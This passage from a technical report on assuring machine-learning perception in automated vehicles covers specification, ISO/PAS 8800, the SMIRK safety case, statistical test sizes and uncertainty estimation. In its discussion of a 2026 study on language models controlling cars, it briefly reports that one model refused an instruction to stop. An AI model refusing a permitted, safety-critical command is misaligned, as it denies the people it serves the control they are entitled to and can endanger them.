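A neural network that detects pedestrians faces both obstacles. The combination has no score of its own, but it cannot score higher than the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain.

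These figures come from one research group's judgement of an edition that ISO has since replaced, and they don't measure how much safety is lost. The rule about variable names can be dropped without harm, because its purpose is to keep code readable and a network has no code of that kind. The loss of inspection is serious because no equally good method has replaced it. Researchers have proposed substitutes for some methods, including measures of how many of a network's artificial neurons a test set activates, but a high score doesn't show that the network's answers are right. Annex A of TR 5469 contains a similar assessment of the software techniques in IEC 61508.

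### Replacing the requirement, or specifying part of it

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing the requirement with one that they can specify. Salay and Czarnecki would make this a compulsory step before any use of machine learning. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can have one, and conventional software can meet it with radar or laser sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement is stricter and may be enough for emergency braking. The car in the Tempe crash would have depended less on a stable classification if its software had worked this way. However, a car that brakes for any obstacle will brake more often for harmless objects. The replacement also fails when the car needs to know what an object is, for instance to recognise a stop sign or to choose what to hit when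 a collision is unavoidable.

Where a full specification is impossible, they ask for the strongest partial one. This can be a condition like the height limit, or a statement about context, such as that a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. It can also be an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a given way. For example, the component must still recognize a pedestrian if the image shifts one pixel to the right or if it starts to snow.

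Invariants are useful in testing because nobody has to know the correct answer. A test program can shift an unlabelled image, run the classifier on both versions and report any difference in output as an error in at least one of them. The engineer still has to choose changes that don't alter the correct answer. Mirroring an image of a pedestrian is safe, for example, but mirroring a "turn left" sign changes its meaning to "turn right".

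A partial specification is useful throughout development. Developers can use the height limit to find wrong labels in the training data, penalize impossible answers during training, and reject them while the car is driving. But a partial specification cannot show that the answers it accepts are correct, because a litter bin reported as a pedestrian also passes the height check.

### A checklist for images: CV-HAZOP

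Engineers who list triggering conditions from memory tend to write down the familiar ones. CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes the search more systematic. It borrows from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. In HAZOP, a team combines each property of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For example, the team might combine "less" with "coolant flow" and ask what happens if a pump slows down.

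CV-HAZOP does the same for everything that contributes to an image: light sources, the medium between object and camera, the objects themselves and the observer. Applied to a sign classifier, it could produce entries like these, which are illustrations:

| Part of the scene | Property and guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Number, more | An oncoming car's headlights add a second reflection to the sign |
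| Medium | Transparency, less | Fog makes the red look grey |
| Object | Surface, other than | Stickers cover two of the letters |
| Observer | Orientation, other than | A knock has tilted the camera |

A team can then mark which entries occur in its test set. If no image shows a sign with stickers, the test result gives no information about the effect of stickers. The method depends on the physics of images and not on any particular classifier, so the team can apply it before anyone has trained one. But because the list isn't based on how a classifier behaves, it would omit the 13 ordinary-looking signs in the example above, which don't look hazardous to a person.

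### ISO/PAS 8800: specifying the data as well

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers of a learned component put much of the effort that used to go into specifying behaviour into specifying inputs and data. The work goes roughly as follows, with the stop-sign classifier as an example:

1. They define the input space, which is the range of inputs the component has to handle. For the classifier, this covers distances, viewing angles, light, weather, damage and the national variants of the sign.
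2. They derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle. The limit of one miss in 50,000 encounters is one, and another could be a minimum distance at which the classifier must recognize the sign.
3. They specify the datasets: which parts of the input space the images must cover, in what proportions, and how accurate the labels must be.
4. They analyse the insufficiencies that remain, look for causes in the data, the model or the requirements, and repeat earlier steps where necessary.

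This gives a reviewer something definite to check, such as the number of dusk images in the training set, whereas no one can verify that the network has learned what stop signs look like at dusk.

The input space soon becomes too large to cover fully. Four distances, four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three degrees of damage and three degrees of concealment make 576 combinations, and testing each with 1,000 encounters would require 576,000 encounters. Developers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different dimensions occurs together at least once. Such a test set includes wet signs in low sun and damaged signs in low sun, but it may not include a sign that is wet, damaged and in low sun. The tests also vary only the dimensions that somebody thought of, so they can miss errors that don't correspond to any condition developers can name. Only tests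 on a representative sample of real driving can show how often those errors occur.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

A safety case needs an argument that connects the requirements, data and test results. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published by the University of York in 2021, is a method for building that argument. Each of its six stages ends with an argument drawn as a diagram of claims, reasons and evidence. Together, the six arguments support the claim that the component is safe enough within its system. The full method calls for 34 documents or other items of evidence.

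Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a complete example and published everything, including the software. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. The case is now a historical example, built around a small image detector called YOLOv5s, but it is worth following because companies rarely publish theirs. The stages correspond to this work:

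| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| Scope of the argument | Described the system, its operating conditions and its hazards |
| Safety requirements for the component | Derived error limits and had experts from the partner organizations inspect them |
| Data | Specified, generated and checked the images |
| Training | Trained the detector and tested it internally |
| Verification | Had separate engineers test it on images that the developers had not used |
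| Deployment | Tested the whole braking system in the simulator |

#### From one system requirement to error limits

The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The "if" concerns missed pedestrians, and the "only if" concerns braking without cause, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a miss as more severe than ghost braking but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. They believed the driver would have no chance to counteract ghost braking.

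A radar first looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. The camera's detector then decides whether the object is a pedestrian, and a second learned model rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The team set these limits for the camera part, among others:

- It must find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It may miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
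- It may produce false positives in no more than 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian at most once.

The last limit is the most informative, since the detector loses only a tenth of a second when it misses a single image. The limit is also stricter than it looks, because a detector that misses 7% of images would miss two or more in about 4% of sequences if misses were independent, which is four times the permitted share.

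The weakest part of the argument is the origin of these numbers. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research, then checked that the figures were feasible and that the system worked with them. They did not derive the limits from an accepted number of injuries, so meeting them does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

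#### Data and results

SMIRK operates only on a rural road in clear daylight, at a maximum speed of 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator had eight human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. They also added five geometric shapes, such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. Three figures and one shape went into the development data. The verification data contained three figures that the detector had not been trained on: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

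These are the results on the verification data. The right-hand column includes the model that rejects unfamiliar images:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

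The component does not meet its requirements as originally written, with or without rejection, although the team concluded that it met them all. The written requirement for sequences allows 1%, but the table of results uses 3%. With rejection switched on, the figure is 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. Without rejection, the detector has too many false positives.

For the first row, the team divided the number of pedestrians found by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The detector alone missed 0.14% of the images that showed a pedestrian. If those misses had been independent, about 0.002% of sequences would have contained two or more, but 0.13% did, almost 70 times as many. The SMIRK results therefore confirm that misses come in runs, even in a simulator with perfect weather.

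Rejecting unfamiliar images cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised misses from 210 to 2,972. Misses rose from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman figure and from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. The development data contained only adults in casual or business clothes, so the second model probably classed his work clothes as unfamiliar. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. About 31,000 images at that range come from his scenarios, so his miss rate there was above 8%, over the 7% limit, while the average for all figures was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues analysed children separately as the most difficult group and found that the limits held for them, but people in work clothes are among the people most likely to be standing on a rural road.

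In the tests of the whole system, SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car, too close for the car to stop. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape. These tests show that the parts work together, but 25 scenarios, chosen by pairwise selection from 2,430 combinations, are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

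#### What a simulated case leaves open

Apart from moving clouds, nothing in SMIRK's simulated world varied unless the team scripted it, so the data contained no mailboxes, deer or shadows that looked like people. The team considers this lack of realistic negative examples a main limitation and says that how to specify such examples for simulated data is an open problem. All the simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature, and none were girls or female road workers.

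Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real vehicle and the work on data and deployment to change most. They have not tested this, and they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car. They have shown that a small team can complete the AMLAS process alongside the ISO 21448 process, and that even a minimal system produces a large safety case. Because they published the safety case in full, outsiders can find its weak points, such as the two different limits for sequences.

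### Do the standards cover these limitations?

One side of a continuing dispute holds that ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 together are enough to manage the limitations of learned components. Under these documents, a developer has to find a component's insufficiencies, reduce them and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer doesn't have to eliminate all errors or define "pedestrian" completely. If the definition is incomplete, the developer can restrict the conditions of use, test more or add a second sensor.

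Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards and regulations and concluded that these "do not fully cover" five limitations of neural networks: poor generalization to new situations, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, and lack of robustness to small changes in the input. They describe ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning.

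Their table gives only moderate support for this. It lists UL 4600 as addressing all five limitations, so a developer who used that standard alongside the ISO documents would find each limitation addressed somewhere. The table also has no entry for explainability under ISO/PAS 8800, although they write that the document deals with it. An entry means only that a standard addresses a limitation, not that its advice is sufficient. They propose assessing safety hazards and deliberate attacks together for each limitation, which helps a team decide where to look but does not supply the missing evidence.

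*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) gives the critics a stronger case. It examines proposals to let large language models control vehicles, for example by turning a spoken "turn right" into a steering command. This is a control task, not a perception task, but it tests the same standards. The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, wrote a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, and tried to support it with evidence. They ran an open-source system called Talk2Drive with four language models and 30 spoken commands. Some answers arrived in under 0.1 seconds, but some of the more capable models took many seconds, and one model refused an instruction to stop.

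The trial was meant to show that such failures exist, not how often they happen, and newer models may be faster. Parts of the argument also remained unresolved. Feakins and colleagues found the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 "currently incomplete" for language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short passages on value alignment, its term for AI behaviour that matches human values and intentions. More fundamentally, a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model did not choose the training data and usually cannot inspect it. The carmaker can specify only its own test data, so it cannot fully carry out the third step of the ISO/PAS 8800 route.

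The two sides mean different things by coverage. The standards cover a developer's duties, and SMIRK shows that a team can carry them out for a narrow detector trained on its own data. But the standards do not specify how much evidence is enough, and a team can complete every stage with limits borrowed from an example. A developer who relies on the standards should therefore list each known limitation beside the evidence that addresses it. For errors that match no describable condition, the only entry will be a measured rate.

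## Showing by test that the error rate is low enough

A test of 1,000 stop signs without a miss is poor evidence that a classifier misses no more than one sign in 50,000, the limit derived for automated stopping. A classifier that misses one in 5,000, ten times the limit, would still pass such a test 82% of the time. The developer has to work out how many encounters would make such a pass unlikely.

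### The zero-failure rule

If a classifier misses a share p of stop signs and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. The developer sets p to the permitted limit and chooses n so that this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A permitted miss rate of 2 in 100,000 therefore requires about 150,000 encounters without a miss. At five stop signs an hour, that takes 30,000 hours of driving, or 30 days for 100 cars each driving ten hours a day. The same reasoning gives the test distance for emergency braking, with kilometres in place of encounters.

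Engineers say the test gives 95% confidence because a classifier with an error rate at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing it. The probability that a classifier that has passed is good enough may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good the classifier was likely to be before the test.

A single miss fails this test. Developers who expect a few misses can plan a longer test that allows them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give the general formula, which adds up the chances of zero, one, two and more failures up to the permitted number. For a limit of 2 in 100,000, it gives these numbers of encounters:

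| Misses allowed | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 | 84,000 | 237,000 | 332,000 |
| 2 | 134,000 | 315,000 | 420,000 |

At 95% confidence, allowing one miss adds 87,000 encounters to the test but makes a good classifier more likely to pass. A classifier with a tenth of the permitted miss rate passes the zero-miss test 74% of the time and the one-miss test 92% of the time. The developer has to choose between the tests in advance, because extending the zero-miss test to 237,000 encounters after a miss would give a classifier at the permitted miss rate a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

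The confidence level is also a choice. ISO 21448, as quoted by Reichenbächer and colleagues, requires evidence "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Kalra and Paddock report that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, a classifier whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing, which is hard to defend for a component whose misses can kill people.

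### The RAND estimate of test mileage

In a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving whole vehicles would need. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles stay below that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

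Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. The fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release, but they found that injuries and crashes are common enough for a few million miles to suffice if none occur.

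The number of years in this estimate reflects the fleet sizes of the period. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time, and 3,000 cars at the same pace would drive 275 million miles in five months. The required mileage stays the same as fleets grow, and it rises as the accepted death rate falls.

### When 150,000 encounters are worth far fewer

The formula assumes that every encounter is a separate trial. If a camera records 30 frames of each sign, 150,000 frames come from only 5,000 signs. A test with no misses then supports a miss rate of at most 3 in 5,000, which is 30 times the limit.

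Counting encounters doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose 100 test cars share a route with 500 stop signs until they have passed each sign 300 times. That makes 150,000 encounters, but if a sign's position or background determines whether the classifier recognizes it, the test has effectively sampled only 500 signs. Extra cars add little variety when they all run the same software. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman on this loss of independence between vehicles. Koopman points out that even if 98% of vehicles handle a dead traffic light correctly, a fleet of 1,000 will still have many cars in trouble when all the lights go out. The developer should spread a test over many places and report the number of different signs as well as the number of encounters.

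The test must also match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member calculated from the RAND figures that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show a crash rate as good as human drivers'. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

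A change in the share of night driving is enough to break a limit. In this example, the classifier misses 1 stop sign in 100,000 by day and 6 in 100,000 at night:

| | Share by day | Share at night | Misses per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test drives | 90% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Customers' drives | 70% | 30% | 2.5 |

The classifier meets the limit of 2 on the test drives but exceeds it on the customers' drives, although its day and night error rates are the same in both. It reaches the limit when 20% of encounters are at night. A developer who reports the day and night rates separately can recalculate the overall rate for any customer, and can restrict the function to daylight if necessary. Measuring them separately requires more data, because a test with 10% night driving contains only 15,000 night encounters.

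According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, ISO 21448 calls for verification and validation that cover the possible scenarios representatively. They argue that only recordings from customers' own cars can show how often each scenario occurs, assuming that fixed observation posts are not representative. They were still developing their method for turning such recordings into probabilities. A carmaker with no similar car on the road has to estimate these frequencies and test how much the result depends on the estimate.

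Labelling errors can hide misses. Suppose the people who label the footage find 99.9% of the stop signs, so about 150 of the 150,000 signs in the test are unlabelled. These will mostly be signs that are hard to see, which the classifier is also likely to miss. If it missed five of them and no other signs, the recorded number of misses would be zero instead of five. Labelling a sign where there is none does less damage, because engineers examine every recorded miss and will notice the error. The hidden misses can be found with the same checks as in the road inventory.

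The developers must also not have used the test data to improve the classifier. If they retrain it on the signs it missed and repeat the test on the same footage, a result with no misses shows only that the classifier now recognizes those signs. Choosing the best of many versions causes a similar problem. If 20 versions have error rates exactly at the limit and each is tested on fresh footage with no misses allowed, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To avoid this, a developer can select a version using other data and then test only that one, on footage that nobody in the development team has seen.

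### What a log with four failures can support

The zero-failure rule ignores what the developer knew about the classifier before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results. But evidence about a development process rarely justifies such a detailed prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

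An assessor who is 90% sure before the test that the classifier misses at most 1 stop sign in 100,000 needs about 75,000 encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that it meets the limit of 2 in 100,000. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs about 294,000, nearly twice as many as under the zero-failure rule. The method can therefore shorten a test, but only to the extent that good evidence supports the prior belief.

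Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines what happens when a log omits the type of each failure. Its example is a safety monitor that checks each action a car's driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. A false alarm is an unnecessary intervention, and a miss is a failure to intervene. An invented log contains 50,000 decisions made under similar conditions, such as dry urban driving by day. Two were false alarms, two were misses, and the rest were correct.

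In the scenarios they analyse, the lowest confidence is

confidence = a × L_good / (a × L_good + (1 − a) × L_bad)

Here a is the assessor's prior confidence that the monitor meets its development target. L_good is the lowest probability of the observed record for any monitor that meets the target, and L_bad is the highest such probability for any monitor that does not satisfy the claim under assessment.

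Salako and Muhammad do not calculate a confidence for the log, but their theorems can be applied to it with illustrative inputs. Let the claim be that at most 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, and let the assessor be 90% sure in advance that the figure is at most 5 in 10,000. The assessor also believes that no monitor is perfect, and can express this in two ways. One is a combined floor, under which all failures together cannot be rarer than 1 in a million. The other is a separate floor for each type, here 1 in 2 million. The lowest confidence in the claim is then:

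| Treatment of the four failures | Combined floor | Separate floors |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as "4 failures", types ignored | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Recorded as two false alarms and two misses | 0% | over 99.99% |
| Types unknown, lowest result of all five possible splits | 0% | 4% |

Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who has only the entry "4 failures" has to calculate the confidence for every possible split of those failures between the two types and take the lowest. The first row may not be cautious, because it gives the lowest confidence only for a model that does not distinguish the two types.

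The zeros arise because the combined floor allows a prior under which a monitor that meets its target never raises a false alarm, and all its rare failures are misses. A single false alarm then proves that the monitor does not meet the target, and no number of later correct decisions can restore confidence. If the log records only "a failure", it could have been a miss, so the same prior leaves some confidence and the less detailed log gives the more favourable result.

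The 4% figure applies when all four failures were of one type. If they were all false alarms, the prior behind this figure assumes that a good monitor almost never raises one and that a bad monitor should have raised about 50. A record of four fits neither well, but it fits the bad monitor slightly better. Separate floors exclude this prior, because even a good monitor can then raise a false alarm. An engineer would also have reason to reject it, since four failures in 50,000 is far below the claimed limit. Salako and Muhammad say that an assessor need not hold these extreme beliefs, only that the stated evidence does not rule them out. The remedy is to record the type of each failure and gather evidence about each type.

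Their own calculations use much stricter targets. The assessor is 90% sure in advance that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a claimed limit. Whether the log distinguishes types makes no difference if the monitor never fails, but it matters if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the log omits the type, about 10 billion further correct decisions restore the 95% confidence. If the log records the type, it takes about 10 trillion with separate floors, and with only a combined floor no number of further correct decisions is enough.

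They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence that the error rate is low enough rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a very long run without failures may mean only that the car stayed in easy conditions, such as a route it drives every day.

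The targets in these calculations are illustrative and do not come from an ASIL or an accepted number of injuries. Whether confidence can ever return depends on the separate floors for each type of error, which are set at one in a million billion decisions, a rate no test could measure. The calculations limit the sum of false alarms and misses, so a component with few false alarms could meet the limit despite a high miss rate. They also assume that the labels are correct and that neither the software nor its surroundings change significantly.

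### Conditions that each car may never meet

Some conditions are so rare that most test fleets never meet them. Koopman (2018) showed in slides for a NASA workshop why this can defeat the usual cycle of driving, finding failures and fixing them. In both of his examples, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
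|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Times the test meets each kind | about 10 | 1% of kinds once, the rest never |
| Miles per surprise after fixing all those seen | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The test cars meet about 1,000 surprises in either case. With many kinds of surprise, fixing a thousand problems makes the car only 1% safer. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which each rare event adds almost nothing to the risk, but there are so many that their total risk remains large. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that finding failures by driving and then fixing them may never achieve acceptable safety if the real world is like this.

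Many such cases involve stop signs. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed sign with a road worker holding a movable one. The pole, the person and the sign are ordinary in both scenes, but the car may drive on after stopping at the first and has to wait at the second until the worker turns the sign to "slow". He also asks how a car would respond to a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. More training data helps only if somebody has recorded such combinations, and he warns that retraining on a known failure does not always fix it.

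The argument is more about improving the component than about measuring its error rate. A representative test still measures the combined effect of rare conditions, but the developer may be unable to lower the measured rate by fixing individual failures.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for a particular classifier, and Koopman puts a question mark after the term in his slides. Test data can give an indication through the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method in which the share of failures of kinds seen only once approximates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. That share is about 99% in Koopman's second example and close to zero in his first. To use the estimate, engineers have to decide when two failures are of the same kind, which is difficult for errors that match no describable condition.

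Rare conditions are also not always hazardous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a network can handle some cases that did not come up during development, while some familiar ones, such as a largely hidden pedestrian, may be too hard for any single type of sensor.

### Ways to reduce the amount of road testing

Testing the component instead of the whole car reduces the required test distance the most. At 50 km/h, the 30,000 hours for the stop-sign test amount to 1.5 million kilometres, about 1/300 of the RAND distance. Misses are much more common than deaths, so a shorter test can measure them. The developer then has to assume that the other factors in the risk formula are right, such as the chance of crossing traffic at a missed sign. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that reliable components still need large amounts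 of data, and recommends stating the uncertainty of each estimated failure rate.

In scenario-based testing, the developer replaces much of the driving with selected situations. Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles*, describe a procedure for approving vehicles in Singapore:

1. Assessors review the safety case and collect driving data from real roads.
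2. They split the recorded situations into basic events and estimate how often values such as speed and distance occur.
3. They generate new scenarios from these distributions, with a preference for dangerous values, and run them in a simulator.
4. If the results meet fixed thresholds, they repeat some scenarios on a test track and on the road.
5. An approved vehicle begins service under monitoring, and its data improve the scenario collection.

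This procedure reaches dangerous situations much sooner than ordinary driving does. It assumes that the recorded situations cover the important ones and that the estimated distributions are accurate for extreme values, where there is least data. Ploeg and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, so recordings of current traffic may not represent future traffic.

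Developers can also test situations that no car has recorded. According to Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), a special team invented rare situations and staged them on a test track, because even a million miles of driving would not include every situation. Such tests can reveal failures, but they do not give a failure rate unless developers know how often each situation occurs.

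A developer can run 150,000 encounters in simulation, but the results apply to the road only if the classifier misses rendered signs as often as real ones. Directly confirming a simulated miss rate as low as 2 in 100,000 would take about as many real encounters as the simulation was meant to replace. Simulation is more convincing for comparisons, such as whether a sign becomes harder to recognize as fog thickens, because a modest number of real images is enough to check the trend.

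With importance sampling, a developer can concentrate tests on dangerous conditions and still calculate an overall error rate. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that random testing may cover almost only safe cases, and so produce too few failures for a confident estimate. Suppose heavy snow affects 1 stop-sign encounter in 1,000, and the classifier misses 1% of signs in it. A random test of 150,000 encounters would include about 150 in snow, with one or two misses among them. If the developer instead records 10,000 encounters in snow and finds 100 misses, the miss rate in snow is 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. Because snow affects only 1 encounter in 1,000, this adds 1 miss per 100,000 encounters to the overall rate, half the permitted total.

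The weight given to each condition has to match how often it occurs. If snow affects 3 encounters in 1,000, it adds 3 in 100,000 to the error rate, which alone exceeds the limit. The developer also cannot use this method to target a condition that nobody has identified, and so still needs a random sample for the remaining errors. Salako and Muhammad cite other researchers who argue that scenario-based testing needs a firmer statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust a simulator.

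A developer can gather the missing evidence in service by deploying in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe an approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer starts with limited use and expands it as safe operation accumulates. At each stage, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a limited future period.

Starting with a small fleet helps because few people are exposed at first. Ten cars that each drive eight hours a day pass 12,000 stop signs in a month. At the permitted miss rate and with the earlier traffic assumptions, they would cause 0.00024 injuries a month, while 10,000 cars would cause 0.24. If the classifier turns out to be 100 times worse than permitted, the small fleet would cause only one injury in about 40 months. It would also miss about 24 signs in the first month, enough for the developer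 to stop the expansion.

This works only if the early conditions resemble the later ones. Ten cars in a dry suburb provide little evidence of how the component will perform in a snowy city. A new software version needs new evidence or an argument for carrying over the old results. The developer also needs an independent map or a review of the footage to detect the misses, and without either would record a month with no failures instead of 24.

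## Containing errors while the vehicle is driving: confidence, monitors and redundancy

Suppose retraining has brought the stop-sign classifier down to one miss in 500, and further work no longer helps. Automated stopping allows at most one miss in 50,000, so the classifier alone misses signs a hundred times too often. The developer can still use it if another part of the car keeps most of its misses from causing harm. The car could ignore the classifier's low-confidence answers, drive more cautiously when an image looks unlike the training data, or compare the classifier's output with a second source of information. All of these measures also make errors, often in the same scenes as the classifier.

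### What a stated confidence means

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0% and 100%. If that number matches how often the classifier is right, the classifier is calibrated: of the signs it labels with 80% confidence, it labels 80% correctly. To check this, developers sort the answers in a test by stated confidence and count the correct ones in each group. Here are two tests of an invented classifier, on 10,000 signs each:

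| Stated confidence | Answers in dry daylight | Share correct | Answers on wet evenings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,600 | 99% | 7,000 | 94% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 65% |
| 50% | 400 | 50% | 1,000 | 40% |

The classifier is calibrated in daylight. On wet evenings its accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, but its average confidence falls only from 95% to 90%. A developer who had checked calibration only in daylight would expect 70 errors among the 7,000 most confident answers on wet evenings, but there are 420.

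Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a confidence score is useful. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence for every sign is perfectly calibrated, but the car cannot use that number to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The classifier also gives scores only for the signs it reports, so a low score may reveal that it mistook a stop sign for another sign, but a sign it misses entirely has no score to check.

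If the car accepts only answers with at least 99% confidence, it rejects 14% of signs in daylight, and 1% of the answers it accepts are still wrong, 500 times the permitted rate. To meet that rate, the developer would have to require 99.998% confidence. Showing that answers with this score really are that reliable takes about 150,000 error-free encounters, as many as testing the classifier directly.

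### Noisy images, missing training data and confident errors

A classifier can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when the image lacks the information needed to identify the sign, for example when mud and darkness make a 30 km/h sign look just like an 80 km/h sign. A better camera or a closer view would help, but more training images would not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. The classifier may misclassify a sign with a new pictogram, even in a perfectly sharp image, because it has never been trained on that design. More training images that include the design would reduce this uncertainty.

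Delseny and colleagues attribute the second kind to the training set being only a sample of the possible inputs. They distinguish it from two other errors that more data won't necessarily remove. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right answers, or training may stop at a solution that is not the best available.

The usual confidence score is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty because of how the classifier computes it. A neural network first calculates a raw score v for each class it knows. It then turns the scores into percentages with the softmax formula:

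confidence in class j = exp(v_j) / (exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_N))

If a sign classifier's scores are 8 for "stop", 2 for "no entry" and 1 for "give way", its confidence in "stop" is 99.7%. If a red advertisement has enough in common with a stop sign to produce the same three scores, the confidence is also 99.7%. The percentages always add up to 100% over the known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". Training raises the score of the correct class on the training images, but it does nothing to keep scores low on images outside the training set.

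Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) report an extreme case in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They gave four networks images of pure random noise, and one of them, VGG16, responded more strongly to the noise than to ordinary test images. Methods based on its scores therefore rated the noise as more familiar than the test images.

### Uncertainty wrappers

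Since the network's own score is unreliable, the car can use a method outside the network to estimate the chance of an error. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes developed one such method, called the uncertainty wrapper, and have used traffic-sign recognition as an example. The wrapper leaves the classifier unchanged. It sorts held-out test cases into groups with similar error rates, based on conditions such as rain, darkness or the size of the sign in the image, and calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each group. While driving, the car determines which group the current image belongs to and looks up that group's limit. A separate part of the wrapper checks whether the car is within the conditions for which the developers collected test data.

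With invented numbers and limits at 95% confidence, the wrapper's table might look like this:

| Conditions | Test encounters | Errors | Observed error rate | Reported upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight, large sign | 20,000 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Rain at dusk | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Falling snow | 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |

The classifier made no errors in snow, but the last row still has the highest limit because 150 encounters are too few to support a lower one. The wrapper therefore accounts for a lack of test data, which a softmax score does not. An assistant that displays speed limits could leave the display blank whenever the wrapper's limit exceeds 1%.

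For automated stopping, even the best group in the table has more than 20 times the permitted error rate, and each group would need its own 150,000 encounters to show that it meets that rate. The wrapper also assigns the same uncertainty to every sign in a group. If the classifier misses a few clean, well-lit signs for no describable reason, those signs still get the lowest uncertainty.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

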